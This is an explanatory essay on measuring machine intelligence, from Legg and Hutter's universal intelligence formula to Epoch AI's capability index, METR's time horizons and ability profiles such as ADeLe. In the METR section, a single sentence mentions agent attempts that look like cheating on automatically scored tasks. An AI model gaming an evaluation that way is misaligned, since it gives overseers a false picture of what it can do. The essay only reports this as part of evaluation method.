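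Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An infinite number of environments cannot all count equally, and unequal weights also mean that the no-free-lunch theorem does not apply. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives those four numbers for $k = 1$ to $4$, but it gives 58 for the fifth. IQ tests treat 10 as correct, and the weights in universal intelligence similarly favour agents that expect simple patterns.

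Expecting simple patterns sometimes leads to bad results. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who repeatedly offers someone a ten-dollar note and hands it over each time the person says "yes", but who will shoot if the thirteenth answer is also "yes". Saying "yes" the thirteenth time is still the intelligent choice, given what the person knows. The measure adds up results over many environments, so such bad luck doesn't dominate the score.

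### Reasons for wanting a universal measure

Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute score rather than a relative scale like IQ. They thought a relative scale would work badly for machines because some may be many orders of magnitude better than others, and each advance in technology changes the population being compared. Giving each kind of system its own test, as psychologists do with children and adults, would not allow comparisons between very different systems. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), Legg and Hutter had already called human intelligence tests inappropriate for a monkey or a new learning algorithm.

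They also rejected the Turing test, in which a machine passes if judges cannot tell it from a person in a typed conversation. To pass, a machine might have to fake typing errors and pretend to be bad at arithmetic. In one such contest, a judge mistook a person for a machine because the judge thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare.

Universal intelligence ranks some simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that remembers which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, because most environments have some regularity it can use. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores lower than this simple learner, because it can only play chess, which is complex enough to have a tiny weight. AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter devised, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far,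 gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because it depends on the same uncomputable complexities as the formula.

The score depends only on behaviour, so a gigantic table of prepared answers would count as intelligent if it worked in enough environments. Energy use and hardware do not affect the score. Legg and Hutter argue that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

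Legg and Hutter were less sure how people would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses, so they thought people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, though only experiments could settle the question.

### A definition that nobody can compute

Legg and Hutter call the formula a definition, not a practical test, and admit that nobody can compute it. Proving that a program is the shortest description of something requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those never stop running, and no general method can identify all of them. Even simplified versions of complexity take a lot of computation. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that an earlier intelligence test had to run more than two trillion programs to find the complexity of one 15-symbol program.

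Legg and Hutter defend their approach by comparing it to the mathematics of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind, although they can only check for some regularities. If they defined it as a sequence that passes a certain set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. By the same reasoning, a definition of intelligence can be useful as something for practical tests to approximate, even if none of them matches it exactly. This answers the complaint about computability well, but it doesn't help with the reference machine, because there is no particular number for a test to approximate until someone chooses a machine.

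### How the reference machine changes the ranking

Suppose there are only two environments. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, while agent B earns 0.3 and 0.8. On one reference machine, the environments have complexities of 2 and 5, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. A scores 0.9/4 + 0.2/32, or 0.231, and B scores 0.3/4 + 0.8/32, or 0.100. On another machine, whose language happens to suit the second environment, the complexities are swapped.

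| | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score with complexities 2 and 5 | Score with complexities 5 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.231 | 0.078 |
| Agent B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.100 | 0.209 |

Agent A scores more than twice as high as agent B when the measure uses the first machine and less than half as high when it uses the second, though neither agent has changed.

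Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of reference machine could affect rankings, but expected it to matter little for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. They also cited a theorem that switching machines changes the complexity of any object by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. A few bits are negligible for an object with a complexity of a million bits, but each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a three-bit change alters the weight eightfold however complex the environment is.

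If complexities can change by up to $c$ bits, any agent's score can rise or fall by a factor of up to $2^c$. The theorem therefore guarantees that A stays ahead of B only if A's score is more than $2^{2c}$ times B's. The required lead is 64-fold for a change of three bits and about a millionfold for ten, while A's lead in the example was 2.3-fold.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, later proved how serious the problem is. In one proof, they take an AIXI agent designed for some ordinary reference machine and construct an environment in which its first action leads to zero reward for ever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward for ever. The environment is computable, so it belongs in the sum. If a new reference machine gives it 99.9% of the total weight and divides the rest among all environments in their old proportions, the original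 AIXI agent scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. The new machine still includes every environment and only makes the others about ten bits more complex.

A similar construction can give almost any agent a high score. Leike and Hutter choose a behaviour that a computer could carry out and describe an environment that runs normally as long as the agent sticks to it, but never gives reward again after the first deviation. With enough weight on this environment, the chosen behaviour scores arbitrarily close to the maximum, even if that behaviour is to do nothing. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective."

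One could object that nobody would choose such a strange machine. Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural, but it is hard to define what makes a machine natural. One could require a short translation between it and some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to identify natural machines by how easily they imitate one another, and found that the probability distribution he needed does not exist. The proof leaves open whether the machines that researchers would choose give very different results. Researchers can only find out by trying several.

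### How much simple environments count

Even with an agreed machine, most of the score may come from very simple environments. In the first version of the worked example, A gets 97% of its score from the environment with a complexity of 2. Perfect performance in the other environment would add only 0.031 to the score, the same as a performance of 0.125 in the simple one. Realistic problems would count for far less. If the shortest description of chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect play would add less than $10^{-300}$ to an agent's score.

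Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) analysed this problem while designing a practical test. In *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) summarise the objection that an environment with a complexity of 1 would make up half of any sample drawn with these weights. They doubt that an agent that solves every problem below 20 bits of complexity and none above is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well on all of them. Some of the simplest environments also give the same reward whatever the agent does, so they cannot distinguish a good agent from a bad one.

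The objection holds for any single complex environment, but long programs far outnumber short ones and together can carry considerable weight. Legg and Veness randomly generated 200,000 usable programs, of which only about 40% had ten symbols or fewer and a substantial share had 20 or more. Programs with fewer than five symbols produced dull environments, but by 30 symbols the researchers could not understand many of the programs.

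A long program can still produce an easy environment. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues point out that the agent may never encounter the complicated part. Legg and Hutter make a related point with an intricate environment that always gives the maximum reward, so doing nothing is as good as any other action. Program length therefore does not show how much of the score depends on solving hard problems.

### Ranking artificial agents

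Legg and Veness turned the definition into a test by generating programs at random, with each extra bit of length making a program half as likely to appear. A plain average over the sample then approximates the weighted sum. Their reference machine used BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which they added a ninth for producing random numbers.

Each program served as an environment. The researchers discarded programs that needed more than 1,000 computing steps between actions. They also ran each program a second time with the signs of the rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random averages zero.

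They compared six agents, most of them on 10,000 samples. In runs of 100,000 steps, the agents finished in the order the researchers expected. The random agent came last, followed by one that tracked the average reward of each action but ignored its observations. Next came three versions of *Q-learning*, an algorithm that keeps a table of the estimated long-term reward for each action in each situation and updates it as it learns. A program that approximates AIXI came first, but it learned slowly and lost its lead in shorter runs. The ranking therefore depends on how long the agents have to learn as well as on the reference machine.

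The order hardly changed when Legg and Veness altered details of the machine, such as the number of different symbols it could store. They admit that a language built around lists or logical rules would favour different environments. But BF was the first and only language they tried, so they hoped the result was not due to luck.

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Several of the agents are improved versions of others, so many different weightings would probably put them in the same order. Agents with different strengths, like A and B in the worked example, would be a harder test.

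### People against Q-learning

Also in 2011, a Spanish and Australian team gave people and Q-learning a simplified version of the test by Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, *Comparing humans and AI agents*). It had seven exercises, each set in a network of three to nine cells. Two characters called Good and Evil moved around the network in a repeating pattern. Good left a positive reward in its cell and Evil left a negative one. The player also moved from cell to cell, and had to predict where Good would go next. Average scores could range from −1 to 1, and random moves would give about 0. Each exercise lasted 20 to 80 moves, and the researchers expected a person to take about 20 minutes to make all 350 moves.

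The participants were 20 doctoral students, researchers and teachers, aged 20 to 50, from a university department. Each took a different set of seven exercises, and Q-learning took all 20 sets. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols on a screen. The instructions told them to collect positive rewards but did not mention Good and Evil.

Q-learning averaged 0.259 (standard deviation 0.122) and people averaged 0.237 (standard deviation 0.150), a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.51). A rough 95% confidence interval for Q-learning's lead, calculated from the published statistics, runs from −0.05 to 0.09, so neither is likely to have been far ahead. Both did worse when Good and Evil followed more complex patterns, and performance was more strongly related to complexity for Q-learning than for people.

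Insa-Cabrera and colleagues thought their test was not general enough to show that Q-learning was as intelligent as the people tested, who were their co-workers. They gave several reasons why the test might have favoured the algorithm. They had chosen Q-learning's two settings by trying 400 combinations, each in 1,000 sessions on random environments. The people had no practice, much like the students who competed with the chimpanzee Ayumu.

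In *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, a master's thesis on the same experiment, Insa Cabrera (2011) reports that most participants understood the exercises only halfway through the test. They also found the patterns hard to memorise, and the colours of the cells distracted them. Legg and Hutter had warned in 2007 about test-takers having to work out the task as they go. When rewards replace instructions, a test measures learning what the task is together with being able to do it.

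Neither side did very well. In a longer trial in a network of eight cells, Insa Cabrera tested a fixed rule of moving to Good's cell if it was within reach and otherwise avoiding Evil, which scored almost 0.5. Q-learning eventually overtook it, scoring about 0.63 after 10,000 moves. The comparison with people allowed at most 80 moves per exercise, so it mainly measured how quickly each side could learn an unfamiliar game.

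The researchers mostly blamed the environments. In 2012 they added that the networks were small enough for Q-learning's table to handle, and that Good and Evil never reacted to the player. The exercises were also unrelated, so people could not use what they learned in one to solve the next. The thesis offers some evidence that richer environments would suit Q-learning less. Adding other players lowered Q-learning's scores because its table had to track all their positions, while the fixed rule did as well as before. No people took that version, so it is not known whether they would have done better.

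Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suspected that the underlying fault was the universal weighting, which makes simple patterns common and complex social behaviour almost impossible. This is a reasonable criticism of Legg and Hutter's formula, but it does not fully explain the result, because the test used one network of each size instead of drawing networks with weights of $2^{-K}$. Legg and Veness objected that the test differed considerably from universal intelligence because its environments did not come from a general programming language. They suspected that its simple random patterns suited algorithms better than people.

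Both teams judged their tests by whether the results matched their expectations. Legg and Veness were encouraged because the agents came out in the expected order, and Insa-Cabrera and colleagues were dissatisfied because people did not beat a simple algorithm. This is a sensible way to check construct validity, but researchers who trust a test only when it confirms their expectations cannot use it to settle a disputed ranking.

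### What defenders can still claim

Defenders can still argue that the formula makes disagreements about general intelligence precise. Two people who disagree about which of two agents is more intelligent can ask which environments they mean, how much weight each environment gets and how long the agents have to learn. Leike and Hutter needed Legg and Hutter's exact definition to prove that the measure is subjective.

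For a fixed reference machine, every agent has a definite score, and AIXI has the highest. Leike and Hutter accept that AIXI may still serve as a "gold standard" for AI, but only relative to that machine. Legg and Veness suggest that a complex reference machine should resemble the real world, so that common problems would count more than rare ones. Such a machine would be hard to build, and comparing species would also require deciding whose world it should resemble, since dolphins and humans face different problems.

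Agents could also be compared without a single number or weights, by ranking one above another only when it Pareto-dominates the other. However, Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other if all computable environments count. For any two agents that behave differently, there is an environment that, after their first difference in behaviour, rewards one of them for ever and gives the other nothing.

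A partial ranking is still possible if people agree on a shorter list of environments. In the worked example, a third agent that earned 0.95 and 0.85 would beat both A and B on any reference machine, while A and B would remain unranked against each other. A partial ranking can show progress when a new agent improves on an old one in every environment on the list.

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, treats each environment as a voter that chooses the agent earning more reward there. Arrow's theorem rules out a satisfactory election with finitely many voters, but not with infinitely many. Alexander's method uses an *ultrafilter*, a rule that specifies which sets of environments are large enough to win. The method produces a consistent ranking without numerical scores, and no single environment decides the result. Mathematicians can prove that suitable ultrafilters exist,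 but cannot write one down. If two agents each win in infinitely many environments, some ultrafilters rank the first higher and others the second, so the result depends on the choice of ultrafilter much as Legg and Hutter's score depends on the reference machine.

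## Capability indices and time horizons for AI models

Legg and Hutter defined intelligence first and left practical tests for later. Researchers who compare AI models usually start with tests that models have already taken and look for one number per model that reproduces the scores. This works better than the animal studies might suggest, because language models that do well on coding tests also tend to do well in mathematics and science. One number therefore captures most of the differences between them. The number is much less useful for choosing a model for a particular job or for comparing models with people.

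### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who sat different exams. A plain average would not work because different models have been tested on different benchmarks.

Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

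$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes with capability around that point. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual data, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21.

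| Capability (ECI) | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 23% | 4% |
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Epoch AI sets the scale of its capability index by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, much as the Celsius scale is set by the freezing and boiling points of water. This 20-point difference corresponds to 36 percentage points on WeirdML and 68 on ARC-AGI. Because the zero is arbitrary, it makes no sense to call GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

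The equation also allows comparisons between models that have not taken all the same benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. An old model scores 73% on the first and 27% on the second, so the second must be 20 points harder. A new model has taken only the second and scores 50%. Its capability is therefore 10 points above the old model's. It is also 20 points above the first benchmark's difficulty, so the new model should score about 88% on the first.

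Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and gives each model a 90% interval. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near the top or bottom of a test provide little information about the model. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, found that estimated capabilities rose in a straight line over time, a regular pattern that random scores would not have produced.

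A benchmark has more influence on the index when its results are less noisy and separate models more sharply. Nobody sets these weights by hand, but people do choose the benchmarks. If most of the 41 were coding tests, the index would mainly measure coding. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, reports that the index uses a model's best score on each benchmark across all the settings tested. A user who pays for a cheaper setting may therefore get a less capable system than the index suggests.

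### Averaging the tests

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, takes the simpler approach of running a set of tests itself and averaging the scores. In January 2026 its Intelligence Index weighted four groups equally: agentic tasks (in which a model uses tools to carry out a job), coding, scientific reasoning and general tests. The advantage is that anyone can see the weights and recalculate the total with different ones.

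In an average, a rise from 50% to 55% on a benchmark counts as much as a rise from 90% to 95%. When Epoch AI's equation is applied to a single benchmark, the second rise implies nearly four times as large an increase in capability. Giving the second rise more weight is reasonable if the remaining questions are the hardest, but not if the answer key is wrong for some of them.

The choice of index may not matter much for broad conclusions. Two of the main findings in *Frontier Lag* kept the same direction when the Artificial Analysis index or ratings based on people's votes between chatbots replaced the ECI. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares the ECI with another index built from different benchmarks and reports a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions.

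### How much one factor explains

Factor analyses of benchmark scores also support a general measure. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that the first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores between publicly available language models, and the first three together explained about 97%. For five or more equally correlated tests, an 80% share would require a correlation of at least 0.75, about twice the correlation between the parts of a human IQ test.

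Some of the remaining variation is systematic. In that study, the second component mostly reflected mathematics and coding. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and preferred three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Epoch AI's article, jokingly titled *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), reported a second component on which Anthropic's Claude models scored high. These models were good at agentic tasks but weaker at mathematics and vision.

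The first factor is strong partly because these samples mix very weak and very strong models. More computing power and better training data tend to raise all the scores together, so pooling such different models strengthens the factor, as pooling two species of animal can.

The same effect makes the correlation of 0.95 less useful for choosing between the leading models. Suppose each index is a model's true capability plus some random error, and the two correlate at 0.95 across a wide range of models. Among models whose true capabilities are only a quarter as spread out, with the same errors, the correlation would fall to about 0.54. Both indices would still rank a 2026 model above one from 2024, but they could easily differ on which of this month's models ranks first.

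### How METR measures a time horizon

An ECI score of 150 has no obvious meaning outside the index. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead expresses capability in human working time. A model's *50% time horizon* is the time a human expert takes to complete tasks that the model is predicted to complete with 50% probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it estimates this figure.

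METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of their successful times. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks. It then gives an AI agent six attempts at each task and scores most of them automatically. People review the attempts that look like cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the agent's results:

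$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}.$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon and $\beta$ determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is two hours and $\beta$ is 0.6, the agent should succeed on about 77% of half-hour tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 24 minutes.

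This equation has the same form as Epoch AI's, but Epoch AI estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the models' own scores, while METR bases difficulty on how long tasks take people. METR's scale therefore doesn't depend on which other models are in the sample, although it assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for machines.

A two-hour time horizon means that an agent is expected to succeed on about half of the tasks that take people two hours. The agent itself usually finishes much faster. The success rate is an average, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

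The human times also come from people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be. Someone who already knows the code could often do the same job faster, so METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do a day of an experienced employee's work.

### The estimates in 2026

At the start of 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for that estimate as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she already thought her forecasts for software were too low.

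The interval was so wide because the model could do most of the tasks. To find where a curve crosses 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. In January, METR had enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number lasting at least eight hours, but that still left only 31 of them (METR, 2026). By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

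METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this time horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year. From 2019 to 2025, they doubled every seven months.

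The update also tested work that requires judgment, and the models did worse on it. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models by trial and error on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Training them this way to choose research questions is much harder, because nobody may know for months whether a choice was good.

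Horizons differ even between tasks that a computer can check. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies a similar method to the WeirdML benchmark and estimates GPT-5's horizon at 14.5 hours, more than six times METR's figure. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 37.7 hours, about three times METR's, though the confidence intervals overlap. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other work, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A headline figure such as "a working week" is therefore incomplete without the kind of work it covers.

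### Is a doubling always the same size?

Growth in time horizons is easier to establish than any one horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in the time people take to complete tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less certain. If METR's human times were all too long or too short by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, would raise horizons by 28% to 47%.

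A constant error of this kind multiplies early and late horizons equally, so it does not affect the doubling time, but an error that grows with task length would. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are.

A tenfold increase in time horizon may also represent different amounts of progress at different points on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to check whether the difficulty of tasks for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. It does over most of the range, but it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which accounts for some of the apparent speed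 of earlier progress.

The results also depend on details of the statistical fitting. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. This change is small compared with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

### High scores and particular jobs

Suppose a model ranks third on a general index but matches the top-ranked model on coding-agent tests at half the cost per task. A software company that cared only about coding scores and cost would have good reason to prefer the third-ranked model. The overall ranking would not help this company choose, because it includes tests the company does not care about and, like the ECI, leaves out price.

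OpenAI measured how its coding agents performed in its own research and published the results in *Research acceleration* (2026). Without human help, the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, they succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a trained model. Both kinds of work are technical, and a manager could not have predicted this difference from the agents' overall score alone.

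*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons based on internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from the ECI. Converting the index into METR's units gave the best model in September an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam's central estimate from OpenAI's internal data was about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter, and the estimate from Google's data was about 9 minutes. Using the same models on both sides makes the comparison fairer and reduces the gap to 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

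Even the smaller gaps are large, but they do not show that the models are 33 times less capable than METR's method implies. An 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete, for example because the instructions are wrong or necessary data are missing. The agent in the earlier example had a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. If 15% of tasks of every length were impossible, its 50% horizon would fall by about a third, to 79 minutes, but its 80% horizon would fall to about 5 minutes. If more than 20% were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon.

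OpenAI's other figures suggest that something like this may be happening. An agent that completes 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks probably has a 50% horizon of two or three hours on that work, more than ten times the 12 minutes Naam estimates for the 80% horizon. Two or three hours is still far less than a working week, so the difference between tidy test tasks and real research is substantial. METR says that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result rather than relying on an automatic check. But most of Naam's largest ratios concern reliability, and a company that has someone check the work may care more about the 50% figure.

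### Profiles of abilities

A single number leaves out information that OpenAI's managers would have needed, while a separate test for every job would be expensive and soon out of date. A profile of abilities falls between the two. Prunty and colleagues compare the problem to predicting a high jumper's results. A coach who knows that an athlete can clear bars of up to two metres can predict the result at any height, but a coach who knows only that the athlete cleared 85% of attempts would also need to know how high the bars were.

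The best-developed method is ADeLe, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Experts write a rubric for each of 18 scales that describes what a question at each level demands. A language model then uses the rubrics to rate thousands of existing test questions. For example, a question might rate high on specialist knowledge but low on reasoning. The researchers check how often the model being tested succeeds at each level to find where it starts to fail. They then rate a new task in the same way and predict whether that model will succeed.

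These predictions were right about 88% of the time for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, according to Microsoft, whose researchers took part in the project. How good this is depends on how often the models succeed, because if a model got 80% of the questions right, always predicting success would be right 80% of the time. The stronger evidence is that ADeLe beat programs trained to predict success directly from the text of the questions, especially on kinds of task that were new to the predictor.

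Adding a new model to ADeLe leaves the other models' profiles unchanged, which is a clear advantage over the ECI. ADeLe uses a language model to rate questions, but that model only has to classify each question's demands using criteria written by experts. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, argue that this partly answers the objection that it is circular to have a language model rate tests for language models.

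Their study, published in August 2026, applied the method to office work. It used 18 capabilities in four families: memory, control of attention and behaviour, understanding of objects and space, and social skills. They rated demands on a scale from 0 to 5, where most adults could meet a demand of 1 and only a small minority could meet a demand of 5. They profiled six AI systems and asked 410 employees in six fields how much each capability mattered for their work. They then combined the profiles with the employees' answers to give each activity a suitability score.

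The AI systems' performance varied more across capabilities than across model families, and different workplace activities required fairly similar abilities. These findings help explain why general indices of AI models work as well as they do. If all the models have similar strengths and weaknesses, and most jobs need a similar mix of abilities, the models' ranking will not change much from one job to the next. However, the models may all lack the same necessary ability, so a stable ranking does not mean that they can do the jobs.

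The suitability score can hide such a gap because it weights each ability by importance but sets no minimum level for any of them. Suppose a job is 90% memory and 10% spatial understanding, and a system scores 5 on the first and 0 on the second. Its weighted average is 4.5 out of 5, but if every task needs some spatial understanding, the system will fail all of them. Prunty and colleagues recommend the scores for choosing which uses to pilot, not as a replacement for a pilot.

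A profile of abilities also leaves out a system's tendencies. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of choosing between \$10 for certain, a 50% chance of \$30 and a 1% chance of \$500. The middle option has the highest average value, \$15. A system could calculate this correctly and still choose badly because it was too cautious or too reckless. In the usual equation, more ability never lowers the predicted chance of success. But a tendency such as caution can be too weak or too strong, so the researchers model success as most likely when the tendency falls within a certain range. Combining abilities and tendencies predicted results better than using either alone.

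### A score relative to an educated adult

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use a profile of abilities to compare models directly with people. They define artificial general intelligence as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Drawing on a leading theory of human abilities, they divide cognition into ten areas, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory, vision and speed. Each area contributes up to 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

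The cap in each area is sensible because a model that knows far more facts than any person gets no extra credit that could make up for poor vision. However, because the areas are weighted equally, a system can still score high despite a serious deficit. A system that matched an adult in everything except forming new memories would score 90%, although a person with the same condition would need constant help. With a geometric mean, it would score zero. Stating that the system can't form new memories describes it better than either score.

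The theory behind the ten areas is based on differences between people, so it may neglect abilities that nearly all adults share, such as noticing that a cup is about to fall off a table. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted in February's *International AI Safety Report* that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but still struggled to count objects in a picture or reason about physical space.

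### Chosen tests and leaked questions

All these measures depend on tests that people selected, most of which a computer can mark. Developers also train models on tasks of this kind, so an index can rise faster than performance on other work.

Leaked questions are a related problem. If one benchmark's answers were in a model's training data, its score on that benchmark will be high relative to its other scores, and the ECI will partly treat the excess as noise. If many benchmarks have leaked, the scores rise together and look like a real increase in general capability. Keeping questions private helps only partly. *How to game the METR plot* observes that METR's 2025 data included only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, and that their topics were public. A developer could train a model on those topics without seeing the tasks.

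With so few tasks, a handful of results could also change the estimated horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because the model failed every task lasting two to four hours.

Adding a test can reverse a ranking even when the scores are accurate. Suppose model A scores 80% and 60% on two tests, and model B scores 60% and 78%. A has the higher average, 70% to 69%. If A then scores 50% on a third test and B scores 55%, B leads by about 64% to 63%. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, found that the more a benchmark's tasks differ in how they rank models, the more easily small and irrelevant changes alter its overall ranking. This is a difficulty for general measures, because they need varied tasks, and a stable ranking may only mean that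 the tests are similar.

### Where people fit on these scales

The ECI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from AI models' scores, but the order of difficulty can be very different for people. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy but score near chance on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Many models have done well on GPQA and poorly on ARC-AGI. On Epoch AI's curve, a person who got 95% on ARC-AGI would have a capability of about 159, well above GPT-5, but a near-chance score on GPQA would put the same person below most recent models. Averaging the two capability estimates would not accurately predict the person's score on either benchmark.

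Testing more people would make the average more precise but wouldn't solve this problem. The equation assumes that a person or model that is better at one benchmark should be better at the others, apart from noise. A factor fitted only to AI models is no evidence that this holds when models are compared with people. The g factor in animals has the same limitation. Fitting an index to people and models together could show how badly one number fits both, and the index might need several numbers instead.

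METR sets the length of each task by how long successful human attempts take, so its method doesn't produce a comparable score for a person. A direct comparison would give people and agents the same tasks with a fixed amount of time or money, and count how many each completed. The result could depend on the limit. An agent that finishes in minutes would have an advantage if everyone had one hour, but over a week a person might catch up by noticing mistakes and learning how the project works.

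## The dispute over ranking intelligence on one scale

Better tests might one day rank people and AI models on a single scale of intelligence, or no such scale might exist. Two leading AI researchers argued about this publicly in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence" and that human intelligence only seems general to humans. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

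Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every possible environment. To Hassabis, a general system could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and large AI models both come close. But he accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from.

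### Are people specialists?

LeCun and three co-authors set out the case against generality two months later (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, 2026). They argue that evolution made people good at what survival required. Walking feels easier than chess, although chess is much easier to program. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, loses to computers, so he is good at chess only by human standards. Many animals can also do things that people cannot, such as navigating by echoes.

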